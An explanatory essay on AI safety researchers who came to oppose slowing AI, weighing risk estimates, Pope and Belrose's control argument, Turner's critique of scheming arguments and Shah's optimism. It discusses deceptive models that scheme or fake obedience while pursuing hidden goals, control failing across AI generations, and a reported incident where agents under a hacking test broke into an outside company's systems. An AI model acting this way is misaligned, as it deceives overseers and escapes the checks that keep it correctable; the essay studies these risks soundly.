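# Former AI safety researchers who favor speed: lower risk estimates or accepted risk

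## The two positions and the decision behind them

AI safety research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm, up to human extinction, and how people might prevent it. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Many people in the field want AI development to slow down so that this work can catch up. A few people who did safety research, or research that donors funded for the sake of safety, later argued against slowing down, and some of them want advanced AI sooner. This raises the question of whether they now think AI is safe, or think it is dangerous and want it anyway.

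A former AI safety researcher who favors speed may have a *lowered estimate*, meaning they now think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, or may have *accepted the risk*, meaning they still think the risk is serious but judge that faster AI is worth it. Which position they hold determines what could change their mind. News that a promising alignment method has failed should trouble someone whose low estimate rests on such methods. Someone who has accepted the risk may have expected the failure, so an argument with them has to be about what people gain from speed.

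In the comments on KatjaGrace's LessWrong post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman wrote that not every accelerationist thinks the risk is near zero. He said some people would happily take a 50 percent chance of death for a 50 percent chance of aligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), while others would refuse a 10 percent chance of extinction even with a 90 percent chance of utopia. Knight Lee replied that low risk estimates and enthusiasm for speed are still pretty strongly correlated. Neither gave figures, so how common each position is remains a guess.

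People in that thread used the word "accelerationist" loosely. Strictly, *acceleration* means bringing advanced AI about sooner than it would otherwise arrive. Opposing a pause is a weaker position. Lee, for instance, called people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "accelerationists" because they opposed regulation. But a person can oppose a pause because they expect it to go badly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists many ways it might. For example, the work could move to less scrupulous developers or into military projects, or a short moratorium could become permanent. Someone who fears all of these outcomes may still not want AI to advance faster than it does now.

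"Former safety researcher" here means anyone who did research on AI safety, or research funded for its sake, and later argued against slowing AI down or made an argument that others use for that purpose. The label best fits people who ran experiments or developed theory on alignment. It is loose for forecasters, who estimate when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do, and looser still for a philosopher like Bostrom, who analyzed the danger. "Former" can also mislead, since a person can stop supporting a slowdown and still do safety research.

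### The comparison

All of these people face the same decision, whether or not they write it down. Delaying advanced AI by a given time is worthwhile when

**risk reduction from delay × loss in a catastrophe > cost of delay**

The *risk reduction from delay* is how many percentage points the delay takes off the probability of catastrophe. The *cost of delay* is what people lose if advanced AI arrives later, above all the lives that AI-driven medicine might have saved. A person's overall risk estimate is not part of the formula and only limits how large the risk reduction can be, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is.

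Bostrom puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023) give 63 million for 2025 in the updated version of *How many people die and how many are born each year?* The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, according to the United Nations (2024), so 62 million deaths a year is about 0.76 percent of the population.

If only present lives count, a catastrophe kills everybody, and advanced AI that goes well would prevent all of those 62 million deaths, then a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. In the LessWrong thread, Logan Riggs did the same calculation with round numbers and got 1 percent a year.

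The table compares risk estimates of 4 and 20 percent. Both figures, and the assumption that a year's delay removes a tenth of the risk, are invented for this comparison.

| Extinction risk without delay | What a year's delay removes | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to delay | Is the year worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | a tenth (0.4 points) | 33 million | 62 million | No |
| 20% | a tenth (2 points) | 164 million | 62 million | Yes |
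| 4% or 20% | nothing | 0 | 62 million | No |

If a year always removes a tenth of the risk, waiting starts to pay at an estimate of about 7.6 percent. This is the ordinary case, in which people disagree about delay because they disagree about danger. In the last row the estimate has stopped mattering: a person at 20 percent and a person at 4 percent reach the same answer, because neither gets anything for the year. (There is an exception at the far end. Bostrom's model recommends never launching at all if the risk is extremely high and safety work barely improves the odds.)

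The calculation is crude, and some of its simplifications favor speed. The 62 million would have lived only if the AI had gone well, so at a risk estimate of 20 percent, the number of lives lost to a year's delay is nearer 50 million. That doesn't change any result in the table. But if AI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even would fall to 0.38 points, and the person at 4 percent would narrowly favor waiting. Counting lives also treats a death at 85 like a death at 5, which is fair only if the same medicine would make the old young again, as Bostrom supposes. A slow rollout of the cures does not help the case for delay much, because even if they take ten years to reach people after the AI arrives, postponing the AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

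### Whose lives count

The largest assumption was that only the interests of people who already exist count. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, and extinction would prevent all of them from living.

Including future people changes the answer, even if there are few of them. Suppose that for each person alive today, nine more would live later if humanity survives. This number is also invented, and it is very low by the standards of people who hold the impersonal view. A catastrophe would then cause ten times the loss, while the harm from delay would stay about the same, so the break-even reduction in risk drops from 0.76 to 0.076 percentage points. The person who puts the risk at 4 percent, and thinks a year of delay would remove 0.4 points of it, should now wait, although neither of those estimates has changed.

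Michael Dickens made this objection to Riggs's 1 percent, saying it holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, and Riggs agreed. Others in the thread gave their own figures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that all things considered he would accept a year of delay to reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points, partly because other things can go wrong while the world waits. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, his figure was 0.002. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that society would endorse a figure closer to 0.01. The highest figure was 500 times the lowest, although everyone had read the same arguments. These are only the stated preferences of three commenters, but they show how widely people's values can lead them to differ even when they agree on the facts.

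### Which term each argument changes

A lower risk estimate limits how much risk a delay could remove. Somebody who puts extinction at 0.5 percent and counts only present lives can reject a year's delay without asking what the year would achieve, since even removing the whole risk would fall short of the 0.76 points needed to justify it. On the impersonal view, the same person needs a further reason, such as doubt that the delay would help, because half a percent of an enormous loss is still enormous.

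The argument from deaths is the plainest form of accepted risk. Those who make it still consider the danger as great as before, but they see more harm in delay because people will die waiting.

Another argument is that human extinction would be a smaller loss if humanity had *AI successors*, meaning AI systems that would take its place as the main holders of power and that might have moral worth of their own. If they did have moral worth, most of the future value counted as lost on the impersonal view would remain. The loss would then be mainly the deaths of the people alive at the time, which brings the break-even back up toward 0.76 points. This argument works only for someone who cares about future beings. On a person-affecting view, AI systems that do not exist yet count for nothing, however good they turn out to be. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who counts himself on the accelerationist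 side, gives most weight to people now living, and so far as he cares about the distant future, he does not favor humans over AIs.

The claim that someone else will build the AI anyway is not by itself a reason for speed, though people usually offer it as one. If a rival will have the same AI on the same date, one country's restraint delays nothing and so adds no safety. It also causes no deaths, because the medicine arrives on schedule from the other builder. To argue for racing, a person has to add that the rival would build the AI less carefully or do worse things with it. Lee thought this was what some people who admit the risk and race ahead really believe, and he called it mostly a factual disagreement about how bad the future would be if another country got there first.

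Doubt that delay reduces risk fits neither position neatly. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks a pause would leave it there has not lowered their estimate. They also have not accepted extra danger in return for benefits, because they don't think a pause would make anyone safer. An observer who knows only that they see serious risk and oppose a pause will assume they have accepted extra danger for the benefits.

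This doubt may also explain more of the disagreement than the risk estimates do. Barnett was very skeptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully lower the risk, arguing that safety researchers learn from building AI systems and using them in the world, which a pause would interrupt. Greenblatt answered that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of AI takeover by about a half or a third. He meant a pause that starts when AI systems can do all the safety work themselves, and that stops gains in underlying capability while practical use continues. Barnett's objection is much weaker against that kind of pause than against one called today, with today's systems.

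Slowing down can even increase the risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use an economic model to argue that faster technological progress can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A society that advances faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and it gets rich sooner, which makes it more willing to pay for safety. But their result applies to faster progress across all sectors, not to speeding up AI alone, ahead of the things that might make it safe. They also acknowledge that acceleration can raise the risk where policy fails badly enough.

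### What a risk estimate has to name

People in this debate usually give their risk estimate as *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. According to Axios' September 2026 explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The explainer lists computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent near the 10 to 20 percent of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and gives no period for either. Hinton said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

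The vagueness of p(doom) estimates is easier to fix than their wildness. Nathan Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can hold the same p(doom) while one expects AI to kill everybody and the other expects a slow *disempowerment*, in which humans lose control of their future to AI systems but nobody dies. One reply to him divides extinction further by whether the machines left behind have any moral value, which is the central question about AI successors. The word "disempowerment" is also ambiguous. According to *Levels of Doom*, another forum post, some readers think it implies extinction and others think it means a fairly good outcome.

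This can change the result of the comparison. Suppose a person gives a 20 percent chance to an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power that their developers never meant them to have, and thinks one takeover in four would kill everyone (these figures are also invented). Their risk of extinction is then 5 percent. A year's delay that removes a tenth of that risk saves about 41 million expected lives, fewer than the 62 million lost by waiting, so the "yes" in the table becomes a "no". Someone who thinks losing freedom is nearly as bad as death will reject that result, and should put a larger loss into the formula. Bostrom says explicitly that his P(doom) means extinction, and adds that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher, since it might not kill everyone.

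The period a risk estimate covers matters just as much. A person who expects advanced AI in the 2050s can consistently give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2035 and a large one by 2100. Barnett's figure for extinction caused directly by AI covered the next 30 years, and he said his p(doom) over 10,000 years was substantially higher. A deadline can also make a delay look like a reduction in risk. If a pause only moves a catastrophe from December 2035 to December 2036, the probability of extinction by the end of 2035 falls, but all anyone has gained is one more year of ordinary life. The formula should use the reduction in the chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

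## Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope: catastrophe judged unlikely

In late 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who both did research on understanding and steering neural networks, published an essay called *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Belrose also argued against pausing AI development, but she barely used that estimate in her argument.

Pope's estimate of the risk had come down. According to *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile of him from Oregon State University, he turned to AI research around 2019 because he feared that the default path would end badly. As a doctoral student he studied how tiny changes to a movie review could make a text classifier label it negative instead of positive, and the work made him less afraid. In September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay against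 the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to new areas while its values stop matching people's. Those who expect such a turn often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope answered that evolution took its course for specific reasons, which need not apply to AI research.

Belrose led research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. One of her projects was LEACE, a method for erasing a chosen concept from a network. She seems to have held a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but it is unclear whether it was ever higher, because her 2023 essay against a pause doesn't mention an earlier figure.

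### The argument for easy control

The argument starts from the access developers have to a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. They can read every weight and change any of them, which is why Belrose called networks "white boxes". Brains are "black boxes", since nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of a brain's 86 billion neurons, let alone adjust the connections between them at will. Belrose (2023) had published her own version of the argument in September, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and the joint essay reuses passages from it.

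Training makes use of this access. Developers choose a measure of how badly the network is doing, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a change in each weight would alter that measure. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that helps most, and repeats this many times:

**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error**

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Belrose credited this method with turning uncontrollable language models into helpful assistants.

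In their boldest claim, Pope and Belrose argued that if a model secretly planned to kill its developers, training would tend to take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improved the model's performance. They reasoned that gradient descent acts on that circuitry just as it acts on the rest of the network, and that the plan does nothing for performance. Belrose considered gradient descent "almost impossible to trick".

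They compared training an AI with raising children. Parents cannot edit a child's brain and rely instead on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. If such crude tools work that well, much more precise ones should work better. Belrose was also encouraged by the brain's innate reward system, which does adjust neural circuitry directly. Its signals are simple enough to fit in the genome, yet they reliably give people parental instincts and empathy for their friends. People who train an AI play the same role as that system and can use far more elaborate signals.

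Researchers can also reset an AI after every experiment and test a change in many simulated situations, which no psychologist can do with a person. The forum post *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical reply, quotes two further steps in the argument. The first is that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, so an AI could learn morality early and would then want to stay moral as it grew more powerful. The second is that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, up to very high levels of capability.

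Pope argued that jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developers' rules, are not a counterexample to the claim that AI is controllable, because the user controls the model instead of the developer. This is a fair point about whether AI resists control in general, but it does little to reassure a developer who has promised that the model will refuse something.

### What the 1 percent leaves out

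Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how brain-like AI might behave, replied to the essay on December 1 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes 2023). He was much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose. He quotes a sentence from the essay that calls AI "a tail risk worth considering" but not the world's dominant source of risk. Neither that sentence nor his summary of the estimate gives a time period. The outcome is also defined a little loosely, since the essay's introduction refers to extinction or "a similarly catastrophic" AI takeover.

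Belrose said in the discussion under Byrnes's post that the 1 percent leaves out misuse, meaning catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Misuse is the estimate's largest exclusion. Pope made a similar distinction two months later, when he told Oregon State University that he put "pure AI doom" below 1 percent but worried that AI might strengthen censorship, concentrate power in few hands, or freeze a society's values so that social progress stops. Someone who counts those outcomes as doom could agree with Pope about the technology and still give a much higher number.

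Even taken at face value, Pope and Belrose's 1 percent estimate settles the question of delay only for someone who counts present lives alone. For that person, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points to break even, which is three quarters of all the risk Pope and Belrose saw. A two-year delay would have to remove more risk than they thought existed. If future people count, even at the earlier ratio of nine to one, a year's delay would be justified if it removed a thirteenth of the 1 percent.

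### Good behavior in training

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having a network's weights is very far from understanding what happens inside it. For example, Byrnes wrote that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, explaining why it did not output "banana" might take decades. By contrast, he wrote, the designers of an airplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly.

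This weakens the argument less than it first seems to, because gradient descent doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Developers can train away behavior they dislike without knowing what caused it. But they have to notice the behavior first, and a deceptive model would hide it.

*Some quick thoughts* uses this point to dispute the claim about murder plots. A model might have a goal unrelated to human welfare and score well in training as a means of achieving it. Gradient descent would then improve the model's ability to score well without changing the goal, since the goal doesn't lower its score. On this account, the secret plan is the reason the model performs well, so its circuitry isn't idle and available for a better use.

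The AI researcher Sam Marks raised a related doubt in a comment on Byrnes's post. He did not trust anyone's understanding of how networks learn, or Pope and Belrose's use of it, enough to rule out models that behave well when they know they are being tested and pursue hidden goals afterwards. He added that this was not his main worry.

Pope had already given an answer in the September debate about a pause. He thought training favors short circuits, because a network can fit a short circuit in more ways than one that spans its full depth. A model that does what its trainers reward seems to need fewer steps than one that starts with some other goal and works out each time that obedience serves it. When a reader of Belrose's pause essay suggested that training might only make an AI play a nicer character, she replied that to "internalize" a goal just means to keep pursuing it in new situations.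 That leaves an ordinary question about how networks generalize, and she thought language models had generalized well so far.

Her definition makes the worry easier to study, but researchers can't safely stage the new situation that matters most, in which an AI could really take power and knows it. Another commenter on her essay doubted that interpretability tools could distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in training. Pope's point about short circuits is a reason to think honest models are more likely than deceptive ones. But to support a figure of 1 percent, they have to be far more likely, and the argument doesn't measure the difference.

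### Systems trained another way

Byrnes objected that Pope and Belrose used facts about current language models as evidence about all future AI. He expected the most powerful systems to work more like brains and keep learning from rewards while in use. Such a system would change whenever it did anything, even reading, so earlier experiments would describe a slightly different system. Its desires would also change through a cruder process than gradient descent. Byrnes thought this kind of process might explain why a person can keep a desire secret for years without the brain erasing it. He asked Pope and Belrose to say publicly that their essay would not apply if powerful AI worked this way, because people building such systems were citing it as reassurance.

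Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She said it applies wherever developers optimize an AI's weights directly. If the system keeps learning, she argued, researchers can include that learning in their experiments and observe its effects in different environments. She granted that this kind of learning is less stable, but said the instability hurts capabilities too. A critic would therefore have to show that it harms alignment much more, and in ways that nobody would notice during testing.

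That is a reasonable reply to the claim that experiments become useless, though it concedes that they lose some of their appeal. A developer can sell the same fixed model that passed the tests, but if the system keeps learning, the developer has to predict what it will become.

Byrnes also thought the comparison with child-rearing overstated parents' influence. He believed children become kind mostly because evolution gave them drives to fit in and care about others. He guessed that these drives would take a few hundred lines of code, and that nobody knows what those lines are. RLHF does not supply them, because it captures adults' preferences rather than these drives. So Belrose may be right that a simple reward signal can produce decent people, but developers would still not know which signal to copy.

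Byrnes's last objection was that even if alignment had an easy technical solution, somebody might not use it. He expected people to build relentlessly goal-driven AI for profit, to win a war, out of concern for the AI's own rights, or to see what would happen, and he leaned toward thinking humanity would not survive it. He said nobody who thought carefully about the subject could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1 percent. Belrose treated such cases as misuse, which her figure excluded. She also expected good AIs to keep rogue ones under control, as good people have more or less done with bad people for millennia (another commenter brought up the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans). She weakly expected defenders to have the advantage, mainly because AI would centralize power.

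Much of the gap between the 1 percent estimate and Byrnes's pessimism therefore comes from what each counted. But Belrose's reason for expecting defenders to win is awkward for her side, because Pope had warned that societies probably don't recover beyond a certain level of centralization, and Belrose herself counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

### From one generation to the next

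Ryan Greenblatt responded to the claim that each generation of AIs can help to control the next. He agreed that this works if every generation can align its successor. But people often use "control" for something weaker: enough monitoring and safeguards to get useful work from an AI without letting it cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. That kind of control may not carry over from one generation to the next. Greenblatt described a case in which every AI smarter than humans is deceptive. The safeguards work at each stage until the AIs' tasks become too hard for humans to check, and then the AIs turn on people.

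Marks agreed, and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose. He thought it was reasonable to hope that each generation could align the next, but without a concrete proposal for how, he could not accept an estimate below 1 percent for the chance of failure. He asked them to include such a proposal in the follow-up document they had promised.

Even a small risk at each handover adds up over many handovers. Suppose, for illustration, that ten generations separate today's AI from the most capable systems, and that each handover has the same independent probability of failure. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure is nearly 10 percent. Keeping the total at 1 percent requires a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 per handover. Failures need not be fatal, and people may catch some of them in time, so the risk of catastrophe could be lower. But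 a shared weakness that appears only above human level would raise the risk, because nine successes would be little evidence that the tenth handover would succeed.

Belrose considered sudden leaps in AI capability absurdly unlikely and thought the methods would probably hold up even if one happened. But in the same discussion she accepted that superintelligence might follow human-level AI in less than a year, if superintelligence meant something like five times better than people. Several handovers could then happen within a few months, with little time to inspect any of them.

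### The case against a pause

Belrose opposed a pause for two independent reasons. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a global one, and that the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. When she works out the practical consequences in the last part of her essay, she therefore assumes that some Western countries pause and others carry on.

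Belrose expected a pause to increase the danger. She argued that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong, and that a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. Before 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and in her judgment they produced mostly theory that has held up poorly. She also expected the least cautious developers to go underground or work for labs in countries without a pause, and those countries to use the pause to get ahead.

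Her most quantitative argument is that hardware would keep improving during a pause. If AI chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all that extra computing power at once, and capabilities might jump. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps, because people would have no time to correct mistakes.

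These arguments against a pause don't depend on the 1 percent estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could accept them, and would have even more reason to oppose a pause if it would increase an already large danger. Belrose claimed that delay would increase the risk, so by her account a pause fails the earlier comparison even before counting the deaths it would cause. Her optimism still matters because it makes continuing without a pause look safe. She thought AI would advance gradually by default and that developers could use well-tested systems to help align the next ones. A reader who doubts this might prefer even a badly run pause to continuing.

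The argument is also strongest against long pauses. At the rate she gives, the computing power that a given sum buys grows by about 32 percent in one year and about 74 percent in two, far less than 16-fold. A pause that also covered chips would reduce the problem further, though she thought that would be much harder politically. The comparison with the years before 2020 is little evidence about a pause called today, because researchers would have systems far more capable than GPT-4 to study during it.

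Belrose was not asking for AI to arrive sooner, and her fear of sudden jumps would be a reason to oppose a crash program. Pope took a more mixed position in the same debate. He thought a pause that applied equally to all the leading labs would very likely spread power more widely, because others could catch up, while one that applied to only half of them would probably concentrate it. He did not oppose regulation in principle.

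### Later evidence

The estimates of 1 percent or less date from 2023 and early 2024, when GPT-4 was the usual reference point, and Belrose and Pope might give different ones for the systems of 2026. Their claim about control can still be tested.

Some later evidence favors their view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared. One of those researchers, Dalrymple, thinks current models are more aligned than he anticipated, but the low end of his range for existential risk is 5 percent, five times Pope and Belrose's figure. The article also quotes the view that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

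Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, made a similar judgment in an interview recorded on June 29, 2026. According to Reed's (2026) summary, Irving thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working when AI moves beyond human level. Greenblatt and Marks had asked in 2023 for an argument about the same step. The need for one has become more urgent, since Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

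The clearest evidence against the claim that AI is easy to control came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, describes how its writer had read warnings about AI for years but had not felt that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years until the break-in.

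The incident bears most directly on the 2023 argument's claims about testing. Pope and Belrose had written that developers fully control what an AI sees and can try it out in simulated environments. In this case, the test itself reached the outside world, and access to every weight was not enough to keep the agents inside the test environment.

It is weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, and breaking into a company's systems is different from plotting to kill people.

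## Alex Turner and Rohin Shah: less alarm without a call for speed

Alex Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about why AI systems might seek power, and later decided that the theorems had little to do with the systems people actually train. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. He has thought for years that AI probably won't wipe people out. Neither man asked for faster AI in the statements below, which suggests that a low risk estimate isn't enough to make someone want it.

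### What the theorems showed

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and his coauthors studied an idealized agent in a world with a fixed set of possible states. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest total score. They asked what the optimal policies for many different goals have in common.

A toy case gives the idea. A robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and settle in whichever it likes. Give the four end states different scores, and let only the end state matter. Switching off is optimal only if "off" has the top score. Across all the ways of dealing out the same four scores, that happens a quarter of the time, so for three quarters of the goals the robot does better to stay on. With n rooms,

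**share of goals for which switching off is best = 1 / (n + 1)**

With 99 rooms the share is 1 percent. Turner proved results of this kind for any world where one choice leaves more options open than another in a suitably symmetrical way. Staying switched on and gathering resources both keep options open, so for most goals the best policy does both. Safety researchers had suspected this before Turner's proof. A later paper extended the result to agents that are not optimal, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes.

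The theorems are mathematically correct, but they count every way of assigning the scores equally, and training doesn't pick goals by assigning scores at random. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo he wrote for a retreat, Turner (2024) said he had misdirected his work on the theorems because he had believed that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments." The theorems still apply to a system that plans well toward some distant goal, but they don't show whether training produces such a system.

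### Reward as a tool of training

Turner's objection to that belief comes from the equations of reinforcement learning. In simplified form, after a network takes an action, the training algorithm makes this adjustment:

**change in weights = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely**

Reward is a multiplier in this equation. A high reward makes the network much more likely to repeat an action, and a negative one makes it less likely to. Turner notes that the algorithms companies use instead multiply by how much better the action did than expected. The network ends up with habits that earned reward in training, but the equation doesn't require it to want reward, or even to represent it.

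He thought Bostrom had missed this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it typically creates systems that seek to maximize a reward signal, and a smarter system would tend to seize control of that signal. Turner called this nonsense and pointed out that reinforcement learning had since become one of the best tools for aligning AI.

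He also thought people confused two kinds of failure. OpenAI once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles because circling earned reward. That is different from an AI deciding to tamper with its reward counter, which its training would not have reinforced.

But the equation doesn't rule out a network that wants reward, since wanting reward can lead a network to act in ways that get it. Turner said the best argument for this possibility came from human brains, which learn partly by reinforcement and often come to care about something close to the reward. His point is an argument against treating reward-seeking as automatic. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it happens in a given system.

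### Rejecting an argument for scheming

Most of the memo is about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had described a "counting argument" for expecting scheming. Under this argument, a schemer can score well in training with almost any long-term goal, while an honest model needs fairly specific goals, so there are more possible schemers than honest models and training will probably find a schemer.

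Turner's answer drew on a draft in which Belrose and Pope used the same reasoning to "prove" something false. Caballero and colleagues (2022) had trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that get those 992 right, whatever they do on the rest, has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions fail on new problems. By the counting argument, the network should have failed too, but it learned to generalize because gradient descent doesn't choose at random among all the functions that fit the data.

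Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, agreed that counting functions was invalid but said he had been counting settings of the network's weights, among other things. Turner thought that was closer to the right thing to count, but he didn't believe anyone could do the count, and Hubinger agreed that nobody understood the space of weights well enough. Without that count, the counting argument has very little force, but Turner also can't use a count to show that schemers are rare.

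He wrote that he was making no positive case that alignment is easy, only undoing the changes that bad arguments had made to his beliefs, and that this left him more optimistic. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of training produces schemers, then multiplies the odds by four because of the counting argument. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which is about 31 percent. If the argument turns out to be worthless, they should go back to 10 percent, not to zero, because they haven't learned anything that counts against scheming.

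Turner thought the probability of scheming "plummets substantially" without the argument, which is reasonable for someone whose fear rested mostly on it. He put off discussing another family of arguments, which appeal to the simplicity of scheming goals.

The memo also covers less than its title suggests. Turner was writing about language models that learn to predict text and then get light training from human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. According to Shah, companies had started to train for autonomy by late 2025, so the memo is less reassuring about current systems than about those of early 2024.

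Turner still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition would push companies to hand economic decisions to AI, that states would misuse it, and that power and wealth would be concentrated in opaque automated systems and their owners. He quoted Stella Biderman, an AI researcher who expected an AI to try to take over the world because someone would build it to do so, a case that Belrose and Pope's 1 percent estimate excluded.

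In the memo, he gave no probability of catastrophe for either before or after his change of mind, and he didn't mention a pause. He worried that activists and researchers were asking Washington for laws based on unsound arguments. He didn't want lawmakers to treat scheming as probable, but he thought it reasonable to have rules that call for decisive countermeasures if anyone observes an AI seeking power on its own. He wanted researchers to keep testing for scheming, and he welcomed the field's turn toward experiments, though he suspected that some of the field's research existed only because of the mistakes he was describing. Someone could cite these views against a particular bill, but they aren't an argument for getting advanced AI sooner.

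### Shah's 90 percent

Shah is a contrast to the others because he never left safety work and may never have changed his mind. In August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, the research group AI Impacts asked him how likely things were to go well by default. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he first said 80 to 90 percent and then settled on about 90, though he objected that nobody can predict the future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called that probability unusually large. Shah considered himself an optimist among alignment researchers but thought he might be a pessimist compared with the general public.

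The other 10 percent in Shah's estimate covers only human extinction caused by AI systems that work against people in pursuit of their own goals. It leaves out slow disempowerment without any deception, which he thought was possible. It also assumes that the AI safety field vanishes, leaving only its past work and whatever conscientious AI researchers do anyway. Someone who quotes his 90 percent as proof that safety work is unnecessary therefore has to explain why a one in ten chance of extinction is acceptable.

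His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and researchers would fix the cause. If AI instead jumped from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more, though he trusted that number even less. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most a one in seven chance, since a higher chance would push the total risk above 10 percent.

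He also doubted that AI systems divide neatly into a goal and an intelligence that serves it. Five years before Turner's memo, he said that networks trained by reinforcement learning act on habits that tend to earn reward, without working out what would earn the most. He said this was a reason to trust the standard arguments less, but didn't show that AI is completely safe.

### The same view, six years later

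Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, came out on June 2, 2026, according to Play Podcasts. The host, Rob Wiblin, says they recorded it on December 4, 2025, so Shah's comments predate the events of 2026. Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google.

He still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He gave no number, so it is unclear whether his estimate has changed since 2019. His reasoning had stayed much the same. No argument he had seen had persuaded him to expect catastrophe, and he thought people would foresee many of the problems and work on them in advance.

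Unlike Belrose, Shah took little comfort from how well current models behave. He had become worried because people might be unable to oversee AI systems smarter than themselves, and today's systems don't yet pose that problem. He took more comfort from the length of training tasks. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on week-long tasks will probably try to get a high score by the end of the week, while taking over the world requires much longer-term goals. The model in this example seeks reward, so the argument doesn't depend on Turner's claim about reward. But it holds only if companies don't train on much longer tasks, and Shah admitted that short-term deception might carry over to long-term goals.

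His view on deception had also changed slightly. In 2019 he couldn't imagine what would convince him that an AI might turn on people without earlier attempts to deceive them. In the later interview he granted that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it was strong enough to win, and that safety methods have to work against that strategy.

By then models had behaved deceptively in tests, which is the kind of early warning Shah's 2019 argument relied on. He had looked into the examples and found most of them unlike the real danger. Some models seemed to be playing an evil AI from science fiction, and one had faked obedience to protect a value that was arguably good. He may be right about each case, but small failures only help if researchers treat them as warnings, and every early warning will be ambiguous enough for someone to explain away.

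A commenter on the LessWrong post *Rohin Shah on AGI safety* raised much the same doubt as Byrnes, that lessons from today's systems may not carry over to very different ones. Shah's answer in the interview was to plan three months to five years ahead rather than try to solve superintelligence in advance.

### Pausing, and what optimism depends on

Wiblin passed on a listener's question about why Shah didn't make slowing AI down his top priority. Shah said that the main obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree AI will take over the world, and that the best remedy is evidence about whether it would. He wanted researchers to establish whether each next step in scaling is safe. He thought the next step was currently safe but that a later one might not be. He said that if DeepMind saw a problem coming and wasn't prepared for it, it might slow down, pause, or go to governments.

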